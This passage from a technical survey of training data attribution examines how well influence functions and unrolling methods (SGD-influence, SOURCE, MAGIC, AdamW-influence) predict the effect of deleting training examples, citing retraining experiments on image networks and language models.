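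Absolute error is the average distance between an estimate and the measured change. Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, describes how closely the pairs of estimated and measured changes follow a straight line. Multiplying every estimate by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves this correlation unchanged. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on the order of the values.

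If the measured changes are 1, 2, 3 and 4, then estimates of 10, 20, 30 and 40 have Pearson and Spearman correlations of 1 but an average absolute error of 22.5. Estimates of 1, 2, 3 and 100 keep the Spearman correlation at 1, while the Pearson correlation falls to 0.79. Either set of estimates could be used to choose which examples to inspect first. A high correlation is not enough for an edit, because the step must also be the right length.

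The linear datamodeling score tests predictions about many examples at once. *TRAK* (2023) used it to compare attribution methods, and *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) sets out a version for GPT-2. It uses 100 random subsets, each containing half of the training data, and a model retrained on each subset. Let I(i) be the estimated rise in the test loss when example i is removed. The predicted score for a subset S is then

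A(S) = −Σ I(i), summed over the examples i in S

The minus sign is there because a subset that keeps more of the helpful examples should give a lower loss. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted scores and the measured losses across the subsets, averaged over test examples.

Removing half of the data usually changes the loss far more than removing one example, so the effect is easier to distinguish from random variation between training runs. But the score assumes that the effects of separate examples add up, and it does not account for the size of the predicted change. It also requires training many models, 100 to 500 according to *TRAK*.

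### The dispute over fragility

Koh and Liang first tested influence functions on a model that meets the method's assumptions, a logistic regression trained on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST with a penalty on large parameters. For a misclassified test image, they removed each of the 500 most influential training images in turn and retrained the model. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

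They then tried a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST for 500,000 iterations. It had not converged, since another 500,000 iterations lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian was not positive definite, so they added damping of 0.01. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86.

This was a favourable test. Each retraining run started from the already trained parameters and lasted 30,000 steps, so it had little opportunity to reach a distant minimum. The correlation covered only the 100 examples with the largest estimated influence, whose effects are easiest to tell apart from noise. Unfinished training may not have lowered the correlation much either, because extra training does not change the correlation if it shifts the test loss by the same amount in every run.

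*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) reported much less consistent results. Its first experiments used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. Replacing the exact inverse Hessian with a stochastic estimate changed the results only marginally, so solver error could not explain most of the decline.

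Basu and colleagues compared a small convolutional network with larger ones on MNIST, using the 40 most influential training images for each test image. When the networks were trained with weight decay, the Pearson correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.95 for the small network, 0.83 for LeNet, an early convolutional network with 44,000 parameters, and 0.24 for ResNet-50. For a test image with a median loss, LeNet's correlation was only 0.28. In the small network, the estimates were good for the most influential training examples and much worse for those at the 30th percentile.

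Two results weaken the conclusion that depth and missing weight decay are the causes. On MNIST, ResNet-18 had a higher correlation (0.49) than the shallower VGG13 (0.34). On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, three of the five networks had higher correlations without weight decay, including VGG13 (0.79 without it and 0.67 with it).

Basu and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The correlations between influence estimates and retraining results were below 0.15, but the retraining results were unreliable. Training for two more epochs (passes through the data) with no image removed lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised it on another by 0.066. Such changes can easily hide the effect of removing one of 1.2 million training images, so the low correlations are weak evidence that the influence estimates were inaccurate.

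Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, argued that the validation procedure may cause the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation. They also showed that the correlation can mislead, since it was about 0.85 both for an Iris model whose estimates were close to the true changes and for an MNIST model whose estimates were far off. During retraining, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST model had left its original minimum.

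Their replication does not settle the effect of depth, however. Epifano and colleagues computed influence only for the last layer and, on Iris, retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed and the usual classification loss, this is logistic regression on fixed features, which is convex however deep the network is. Basu and colleagues had tested the harder, non-convex case. In the larger networks that Epifano and colleagues trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. They acknowledge that they could not determine exactly where the validation procedure fails.

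Both groups used warm starts. Basu and colleagues justified this with a comparison in which warm and cold starts gave similar parameters and correlations. Later measurements on other networks showed large differences between the two.

### Five steps from retraining to the estimate

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts of the disagreement by moving from retraining to the influence estimate one change at a time. For each of 20 randomly chosen training examples, they retrained without the example from a cold start, then switched to a warm start (the warm-start gap). Next, they added the penalty on movement that damping implies (the proximity gap) and changed the objective so that the network no longer gains from continuing its unfinished training (the non-convergence gap). Finally, they replaced the curved response with its tangent (the linearization error) and computed the tangent step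 with LiSSA instead of by training (the solver error).

The table shows the size of each part as the average distance between the two networks' outputs on the training data. The distances depend on the scale of the outputs, so they can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
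| Logistic regression, tumour data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected network, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

In the image networks, almost all of the disagreement with retraining arises before the response is linearized, so a better solver would barely improve the prediction of retraining. The transformer, the only language model in the experiments, is a partial exception because its linearization error is about a sixth of its proximity gap, which is too large to ignore even when only one example is deleted.

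Bae and colleagues also varied the training of a fully connected network on MNIST. Longer training shrank the non-convergence gap, and more weight decay shrank every part of the error, in line with Basu and colleagues' results on small networks. But Bae and colleagues found no strong relationship with depth. Stronger damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so tuning the damping to make the computation accurate can move the estimate further from the result of retraining.

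### The proximal Bregman response function

The objective that Bae and colleagues used to remove the effect of unfinished training defines a new target for influence functions, the proximal Bregman response function. Let θˢ be the trained parameters, whether or not training has converged, and f(θ, xᵢ) the network's output for training input xᵢ. The response to removing weight ε from example z is the θ that minimises

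(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The middle term raises the loss on z, and the last term, in which γ is the damping strength, keeps the parameters close to where they were. The first term keeps the predictions on all the training data close to the current ones. It uses the Bregman divergence, which is the gap between the loss and its tangent at the current output. Writing ℓᵢ(y) for the loss on example i when the network's output is y, and yˢ for the current output, the divergence is

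Dᵢ(y, yˢ) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ)

For the loss ½(y − t)², this simplifies to ½(y − yˢ)², where the network's own prediction yˢ replaces the label t. For cross-entropy, the predicted probabilities similarly act as the labels.

When the loss is convex in the outputs, the divergence is zero at the current predictions and never negative. The trained parameters therefore minimise the new objective at ε = 0 even if training stopped early. The divergence also has zero slope at that point. This removes the residual part of the Hessian and leaves exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix G plus damping. With g again for the gradient of the loss on z, the response starts out with slope

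(G + γI)⁻¹ g

The damped Gauss-Newton formula that practitioners already use gives the exact slope of the new response, even if training has not converged or the loss is not convex in the parameters.

The average of the numbers 1 to 10 shows how this target differs from retraining. Suppose training stops at 4 instead of 5.5, and the number 10 is then deleted. A warm start moves the parameter up to 5, a change of +1, because finishing the training raises it by more than the deletion lowers it. The influence step at 4 is −0.6, and the proximal Bregman response without damping is −0.67. Two completed training runs, with and without the 10, would differ by −0.5. The influence step therefore gets the sign of the deletion's effect right, unlike the warm start alone.

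Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with all three targets on MNIST. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only 20 deletions per network, the individual correlations with retraining are rough, but the Spearman correlations show the same contrast, at most 0.12 with cold-start retraining and at least 0.52 with the proximal Bregman response. Bae and colleagues deleted examples at random, whereas Koh and Liang selected the most influential ones. Random examples usually have smaller effects, which probably lowered the correlations with retraining.

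Influence function estimates closely match the proximal Bregman response, but both use the same damping and depend on the current predictions. The match therefore shows that the estimates are computed accurately, but not that the response is a useful target.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary retraining, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same parameters, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and added the difference between the two results to the original parameters. Taking the difference cancels most of the effect of further training. On four datasets, the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for an ordinary warm start. Much of the disagreement with warm starts therefore comes from unfinished training, and influence functions capture part of the effect of a deletion on a continued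 run.

### A nearby stationary point that training may not reach

*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) shows that the classical derivation works without convexity, as long as the Hessian at the trained parameters has no zero eigenvalue. For every small enough reweighting of the training data, there is then exactly one nearby point where the gradient of the reweighted loss equals the original gradient at the trained parameters. The usual influence step is the first-order approximation of the move to that point. If the original gradient was zero, the new point is also stationary, and if training ended at a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, the new point is also a minimum.

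If the Hessian does have zero eigenvalues, the same argument justifies using the pseudo-inverse.

But the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will reach this point. If the trained parameters are at a saddle point, for example, the nearby stationary point is also a saddle point, and gradient descent will normally move away from it.

Negative curvature can also make two training runs diverge. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so the displacement grows if λ is negative and shrinks if λ is positive and η is small enough. Schioppa and colleagues measured an eigenvalue of about −5 in a ResNet. At a learning rate of 0.01, a displacement in that direction would grow by 5% per step, and by a factor of about 130 over 100 steps if the curvature stayed the same.

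They proved a general limit on how far two runs can separate when one of them uses slightly different weights on the data. Let S be the sum of the learning rates over all steps. After training, the distance between the two sets of parameters is at most

C ε S (1 + exp(2AS))

where C limits how much the reweighting can change the gradient per unit of ε, and A limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change with the parameters. The linear approximation behind influence functions needs this distance to remain small. Because of the exponential, a change of weight that is small enough for a short run may be far too large for a long one.

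The runs could separate more slowly than this upper limit allows, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance between them. They continued training a BERT language model on sentiment classification and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, giving extra weight to 16 training examples. Although both runs in each comparison used the same batches in the same order, the distance grew exponentially with S. For BERT, the fitted growth rates ranged from 30 to 130, so a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would multiply the distance by 1.3 to 3.7.

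They also continued training with one example slightly downweighted and checked whether influence scores predicted the changes in loss. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily.

Even a warm start with identical batches may therefore match the influence estimate only briefly. Koh and Liang's small network still had a correlation of 0.86 after 30,000 steps, so the speed of the decline varies between networks. It may depend on how close the network is to a minimum, because displacements shrink near one with positive curvature.

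### Which uses survive

Both sides of the dispute can accept that influence functions often predict retraining poorly in deep networks, but they disagree about whether retraining is the right standard. Basu and colleagues treat the result of retraining as what the method should estimate, so they count a low correlation with it as a failure. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions accurately estimate how the current model responds to a local change, which is enough for most applications.

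Someone who asks for their data to be erased wants a model that no longer depends on it. Even a perfect estimate of the proximal Bregman response would not provide that, because the response is designed to preserve the current predictions, including those the network learned from the deleted data. In the model with parameters a and b, it leaves b at 1, a value learned only from the deleted example, whereas a cold start leaves b at 0.

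The same problem affects forecasts of how a model would perform after retraining on cleaned data. An accurate estimate of the local response would not be enough to predict that performance.

The search for wrong labels still works under either reading because it needs only a rough ranking. Bae and colleagues found that both influence functions and the proximal Bregman response helped locate wrong labels in a corrupted version of MNIST.

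Influence scores can also guide brief corrections. To fix a wrong prediction, Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the correct answer for the test example, and trained for up to 50 more steps. On sentiment classification, this worked much better than relabelling random examples that originally had the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was only 2% higher, and corrections took 6% fewer steps. The short training run keeps the model within the range where the influence estimate has some predictive value. The procedure changes a prediction but does not erase what the model learned from the original labels.

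An influence score can support the claim that a model's prediction is currently sensitive to a training example, but in a deep network it cannot support the stronger claim that training without the example would have changed the prediction.

Retraining is also an imperfect standard, because its result varies with the random initialization and batch order. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the result as a distribution, and the task is to predict how that distribution changes with the dataset. They also use this framework to derive influence functions as a limit of methods that differentiate through the training run, without assuming convexity.

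Estimating the effect of one example on the average outcome can take many runs. Suppose deleting an example changes the average loss by 0.001, while the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. Reducing the standard error to the size of the effect would take 200 independent pairs of runs, each pair having one run with the example and one without it. If each deletion is retrained only once, a low correlation between the influence estimates and the retrained results may therefore come mostly from noise. But noise cannot explain the disagreement in the model with parameters a and b, where training involves no randomness and the influence function still misses the whole effect.

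*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) treats distinguishing the target from its approximation as a major lesson of this research. It adds that if a system's behaviour affects the data it later learns from, deleting a record would also have changed that later data. Retraining on the remaining records leaves this effect out.

### Tests on language models

One document rarely has a measurable effect on a large language model, so recent tests mostly use groups of documents. Some tests retrain the model and measure the change. Others test retrieval by checking whether the highest-scoring documents contain the relevant fact or grammatical pattern. Good retrieval is useful, but it does not show that the model would behave differently without those documents.

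Retraining tests give influence functions mixed support. *TRAK* found that influence-function estimators had significantly worse linear datamodeling scores than its own method for neural networks on standard image and language tasks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to study how a language model with 67 million parameters learns grammar, and checked the method with 270 models trained without various groups of data. The paper cautions that this check does not mean the scores predict the size of the retraining effect. It also says that influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response rather than leave-one-out retraining.

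The starting point matters in these tests too. In one test, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* ranks blocks of text by influence and then retrains GPT-2 on altered data. Each run starts from the pretrained weights and lasts three epochs. This is a cold start for the fine-tuning, but all runs share the same much longer pretraining, so they are more likely to end near one another than runs from random weights. That makes the test easier for a local method, and the test's results may not carry over to removing documents from the pretraining data.

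Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or supported a fact, then tested attribution only on queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, filtering reduced accuracy from 86% to 54% in the largest model, so the removed sentences clearly mattered as a group. But Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the individual sentences that scored highest, so the experiment does not test whether the scores predict the effect of retraining without those sentences.

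Facts were harder to trace. In the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences per query mentioned both entities in the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Sentences about one entity can also affect which answer the model prefers, so this result is not necessarily a failure of attribution. For rarer entities, the filtering had also removed sentences that mentioned only one entity, so we cannot tell from the retrained models which kind of sentence mattered more.

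In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled the evidence more tightly by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on invented facts, so the training documents were the only possible source of the answers. When they raised the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 for one type of fact, the share of the correct documents that TRAK ranked at the top fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The share for the influence method EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45. BM25, a standard search formula that only compares words, did well throughout.

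The influence estimates may have been accurate despite these results. If 50 documents teach the same fact, the model will probably still learn it after one is deleted. Exact leave-one-out retraining could therefore give each document a score near zero and fail the same retrieval test. Conversely, BM25 can pass the test without using the model.

The loss function accounts for part of the poor retrieval. Cross-entropy gives almost no gradient for a word that the model already predicts confidently, just as the perfectly fitted example in the model with parameters a and b had no gradient. Yu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy gradient with that of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability of the correct word. This divides the gradient by 1 − p, which makes it a hundred times larger at p = 0.99. They also averaged only the highest word scores in each document. In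 one setting, the two changes together raised the share of correct documents found by a simple gradient comparison from 0.01 to 1.00.

Another possible check is whether attribution methods agree with each other. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Methods from different categories (gradients, internal states, text embeddings and word overlap) agreed only weakly, and how much they agreed depended on the task. Two methods can therefore do similarly well in retrieval while ranking most of the training data differently, and at most one of those rankings can match the effects of retraining.

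Yu and colleagues also tested the log-odds change with retraining, on an existing fact-tracing benchmark. It improved the results for TRAK, EK-FAC and the simple gradient comparison by a factor of up to 4.9. The same change can therefore improve both retrieval and the prediction of retraining. But the improved score no longer uses the gradient of the training loss, so it does not estimate the influence function in the original sense.

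## Following the training run instead of the final minimum

The formulas so far use only the trained parameters and treat them as a minimum. But those parameters come from a known sequence of updates, and each update depends smoothly on the weights of the examples in its batch, so we can differentiate through the sequence. This method, called unrolling, doesn't require convexity, a finished training run, or inverting a Hessian.

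### Carrying a change through the later steps

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, derived the formula for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters using the average gradient over a small batch of examples. With learning rate ηₜ and average batch loss Lₜ, step t is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇Lₜ(θₜ)

Now repeat the run with the same initialization, batches and learning rates, but leave out the gradient of example z when its batch comes up at step s. Let dₜ be the parameters of the second run minus those of the first. This gap is zero up to step s. If the batch has B examples and gₛ is the gradient of the loss on z at that point, the omission creates a gap of

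dₛ₊₁ = (ηₛ/B) gₛ

From then on, both runs use the same batches but start each step from slightly different points:

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − ηₜ [∇Lₜ(θₜ + dₜ) − ∇Lₜ(θₜ)]

For a small gap, the difference in brackets is approximately Hₜdₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch loss at θₜ. Each later step therefore multiplies the gap by Mₜ = I − ηₜHₜ, and after the last step, T, the gap is

final gap ≈ M_T … Mₛ₊₂ Mₛ₊₁ (ηₛ/B) gₛ

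If training uses z several times, the estimate adds one such term for each use. Hara and colleagues called the true gap SGD-influence, but later papers and the comparisons below use that name for this estimate. To estimate the effect on a test loss, one starts with the test gradient and multiplies it by the same matrices in reverse order. This scores every training example in a single backward pass, with one Hessian-vector product per step.

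With one parameter, Mₜ is 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 2, each step multiplies the gap by 0.8. An initial gap of 0.01 then shrinks to about 0.0001 after 20 steps, because both runs approach the same minimum. If the curvature is −2, each step multiplies the gap by 1.2, and the same initial gap grows to about 0.38 after 20 steps.

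The product is accurate only while the gap stays small. At θ = 0, the loss ¼θ⁴ − θ² has a curvature of −2 and zero gradient, so a run that starts there stays there. A run that starts at 0.01 moves towards the minimum at about 1.41. After 20 steps, the true gap between the runs is 0.373, close to the estimate of 0.383. After 40 steps, the true gap is 1.41, but the estimate is 14.7.

SGD-influence thus does not assume that training reaches a minimum, that the curvature is positive or that the inverse Hessian is accurate. It also describes the second run precisely instead of assuming that retraining returns to the nearby minimum. This removes the gaps caused by unfinished training, warm starts and damping. The remaining assumption is that the response is linear in the edit.

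Hara and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error for non-convex losses. The bound is proportional to how fast the Hessian can change, so it is zero for a quadratic loss when z is used only once. But it grows exponentially with √T, even if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

They also tested the estimate on sets of 200 training examples, small enough to repeat the training run with each example left out in turn. For networks with two layers of eight units, SGD-influence had an average Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs are in the right order, of 0.75 on census data and 0.45 on both newsgroup posts and handwritten digits. Influence functions with damping of 1 scored 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 respectively. For logistic regression, SGD-influence scored 0.93 to 0.95 and influence functions 0.70 to 0.85. The comparison favours SGD-influence because the reference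 was a repeated SGD run rather than a new minimum, but the repeated run is also closer to what practitioners do when they retrain.

### Approximate and exact unrolling

Unrolling needs the parameters at every step, which take up a great deal of memory in a large model. SOURCE, the method of Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, needs only a few saved checkpoints. It divides training into segments and treats the average Hessian and gradient as constant within each one. In a segment of K steps with learning rate η, the product of matrices then multiplies a gap along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by approximately

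exp(−ηKλ)

With η = 0.1 and K = 100, this is 0.00005 for an eigenvalue of 1 and 0.99 for an eigenvalue of 0.001. Later training therefore erases early differences in steep directions and preserves them in flat ones.

An example used within the segment produces a movement of 1/n times its average gradient, multiplied by

[1 − exp(−ηKλ)] / λ ≈ 1 / (λ + 1/(ηK))

With a single segment, this method is almost a damped influence function. The length of the training run sets the damping, as the number of rounds does in LiSSA. The influence function estimates how far the minimum moves, while unrolling estimates how far the run could have moved in the available time.

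Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints and three segments in most experiments. SOURCE generally predicted retraining better than influence functions did, especially for networks trained for only three epochs or on two datasets in turn. However, SOURCE uses EK-FAC, which has no negative eigenvalues, so it reintroduces some curvature error and cannot represent how a gap grows under negative curvature. When only one example was removed, agreement with retraining dropped sharply for every method they compared.

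*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) makes neither approximation. It differentiates a test loss with respect to the weight of each training example, through every update and the optimizer's internal state. An algorithm called REPLAY regenerates intermediate states as needed, so the number of states in memory grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. MAGIC keeps the initialization and batch order fixed, so it estimates how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

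The predictions are very accurate for small deletions. Across retraining runs that each left out a random 1% of the data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning the language model Gemma-2B, where earlier methods did no better than chance. The predicted losses were also about the right size, unlike those of TRAK and EK-FAC.

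MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as a training run for each test example. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this when there are many test examples, because one backward pass can handle any weighted combination of their losses. Deleting training data, however, requires the new parameters, not just predictions of test losses. Differentiating forwards through the run gives the first-order change in the parameters, but it goes through every training step, so it saves no computation over retraining once.

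MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth in this sense. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred preliminary training steps are enough to fix this, but MAGIC then ignores the influence of the data used in those steps.

### Optimizer, learning rate and remaining steps

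*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures where the errors of unrolling come from. Its target is trajectory-specific leave-one-out, the change in validation loss when one example is left out of a single update and training then continues with the same batches. This is the counterfactual in the derivation above. The target avoids the random variation of ordinary leave-one-out retraining, but it is narrower, because in a run with several epochs the example still contributes to other updates.

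The first source of error is the optimizer. Developers train most modern networks with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Leaving out an example changes both averages, which carry the change into later steps. The SGD formula ignores this, so Deng and colleagues derived AdamW-influence, which tracks the changes in the parameters and both averages. The combined vector is three times as long as the parameter vector alone, and the method takes about three times as much computation as SGD-influence.

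The table shows Spearman correlations between estimated and true effects for networks trained with AdamW at the highest and lowest learning rates in the main comparison. Llama 3.2-1B is a language model with about a billion parameters, fine-tuned here on 512 examples of instructions and answers.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
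| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence was better in every row, but SGD-influence was better when the networks were trained with SGD. For the fully connected network trained with SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, SGD-influence reached 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047. The formula therefore has to match the optimizer. Even with the right formula, the estimates for the convolutional network were almost useless at a learning rate of 0.001, a common choice for AdamW.

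The error of the linear approximation depends on the learning rate. In the scalar version of the SGD formula, the first term the approximation drops at each step is half the learning rate, times the third derivative of the loss, times the square of the gap. Later steps carry this error forward and add their own. As expected, Deng and colleagues found in both MNIST networks that the distance between the estimated and true parameter changes increased with the learning rate and with the number of steps left after the omission. For examples used near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested.

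Some of the remaining error comes from sources other than linearization. Deng and colleagues replaced the Hessian with an average of products of the examples' gradients, which again has no negative eigenvalues. For the convolutional network and the language models, they also computed the estimates on random subsets of the parameters. These shortcuts may explain why lowering the convolutional network's learning rate further, to 0.000001, left its correlation at 0.767, while the fully connected network's correlation rose to 0.948.

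The high correlations at low learning rates also come from runs in which the parameters change little. AdamW typically changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. The MNIST runs lasted 78 steps, so at a learning rate of 0.00001 most parameters moved by less than about 0.0008 in total. Good estimates in such a run do not show that the method would work over a full training run.

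### Predicting the error without retraining

Deng and colleagues also derived an error proxy, a quantity that indicates which estimates are least reliable. Let d be the estimated gap at step t, as AdamW-influence computes it, and vᵢ the running average of the squared gradient for parameter i. The error that the step adds to that parameter is roughly proportional to

ηₜ [‖d‖²/√vᵢ + (Hₜd)ᵢ²/vᵢ]

The first term comes from the changing curvature of the loss and the second from AdamW's use of squared gradients. Both are quadratic in the gap, so doubling an example's estimated effect on the parameters roughly quadruples the error it contributes per step. The proxy adds these errors over the remaining steps and ignores how later steps would shrink or amplify them. It needs only the original run and one extra Hessian-vector product per step.

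Deng and colleagues compared the proxy with the true parameter error for 4,992 training examples in each of four settings (two MNIST networks, each at two learning rates). The Spearman correlations were between 0.83 and 0.89. The proxy can therefore identify the examples whose estimates are least reliable, but a rank correlation does not show that it is an upper bound on the error. They did not validate it on the language models or on deletions from every epoch.

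The accumulated error mattered in their experiments on choosing training data. At each step, they scored candidate examples by their estimated effect on the validation loss K steps later and trained on the best half. For the fully connected network, the best of the four values of K they tried was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A larger K captures more of an example's effect, but the estimate becomes unreliable sooner at a high learning rate.

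### Exact derivatives and large errors

MAGIC provides a cleaner test of linearization because it does not approximate the curvature. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied it to GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. In a model with 86 million parameters, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards through the 30,518-step run. Over the whole run, this growth compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. The largest number 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10³⁸, so 44.7% of the scores were not finite numbers.

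Clipping the derivative made every score finite, but the correlation with retraining was only 0.22 for one random seed and 0.17 for another, neither distinguishable from chance with 12 retraining runs each. Clipped scores are no longer exact derivatives, so this result alone cannot distinguish linearization error from numerical error. But even an exact derivative near 10⁵⁰ would not predict the effect of deleting a block of text, because the deletion cannot change the loss by that much. The linear prediction could hold only for an extremely small change in weight.

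Over short stretches of training, the same method worked well. Lee and colleagues trained a model with 152 million parameters for another 100 steps from each of four checkpoints. They then compared the method's scores with the results of retraining without 1% of the new text blocks, and the median correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. In the smaller model, the median correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.94 over 100 steps, but fell to 0.28 over 200 steps and −0.08 over 400. Batch size and the number of steps varied together across the wider set of experiments, so Lee and colleagues do not single out either as the main cause. Retraining started from the same checkpoint and used the same batch order, so different starting points and random variation between runs do not explain the decline.

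The scores also apply to only one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the batch size, optimizer or damping but kept the same text blocks, the rankings of the blocks were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.09).

Linearization can fail completely even without negative curvature or numerical problems. Take the earlier model that predicts a for one example and b for the other, with both targets equal to 1, and train it on the average loss from a = b = 0 with a learning rate of 0.2. If the second example has weight w, then after T steps

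b = 1 − (1 − 0.1w)ᵀ

Deleting the example sets w to 0, so b stays at 0. Unrolling uses the exact slope at w = 1 and predicts that deletion changes b by −0.1T × 0.9ᵀ⁻¹.

| Steps | True change in b | Change predicted by unrolling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 10 | −0.65 | −0.39 |
| 100 | −1.00 | −0.0003 |

Slightly reducing the example's weight only slows b's approach to 1, and after 100 steps the delay no longer matters, but if the example is removed, b never moves. The loss is convex, the derivative is exact and both runs start from the same point, so the whole error comes from treating the response to the deletion as linear.

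## How error grows with the size of an edit

An influence estimate extrapolates linearly from the parameters' initial response to an edit, so curvature in the true response causes more error as the edit gets larger. Linear regression is the simplest setting for measuring this error, because its loss is exactly quadratic and a formula gives the exact effect of deleting any group of examples.

### Deleting a group from a linear regression

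Let X be the matrix with one row of inputs for each training example, and X_S the rows that belong to the k deleted examples. Let r be the list of residuals on those examples, each the current prediction minus the target. For a group, leverage becomes a k × k matrix:

V = X_S (XᵀX)⁻¹ X_Sᵀ

The diagonal of V holds the leverages of the separate examples. An off-diagonal entry, the cross-leverage of two examples, measures how far the prediction for one would move if the target of the other rose by 1. *Most Influential Subset Selection* derives the exact effect of the deletion, which one can set beside the influence step:

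true change = (XᵀX)⁻¹ X_Sᵀ (I − V)⁻¹ r

influence step = (XᵀX)⁻¹ X_Sᵀ r

The influence step omits the factor (I − V)⁻¹, which equals the infinite sum I + V + V² + …. Keeping only the first term, I, gives the influence step, and each further term adds one more order of the Taylor expansion of the response. For a single example, V is its leverage h, and multiplying the influence step by the missing factor 1/(1 − h) gives the Newton step.

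For the average of the numbers 1 to 10, every entry of V is 1/10. Deleting the numbers 6 to 10 moves the average from 5.5 to 3, a shift of −2.5. The residuals of the five deleted numbers sum to −12.5, so the influence step is −12.5/10 = −1.25, half the true shift. If the deleted group makes up a fraction p of the numbers, the influence step is 1 − p times the true shift, whichever numbers the group contains.

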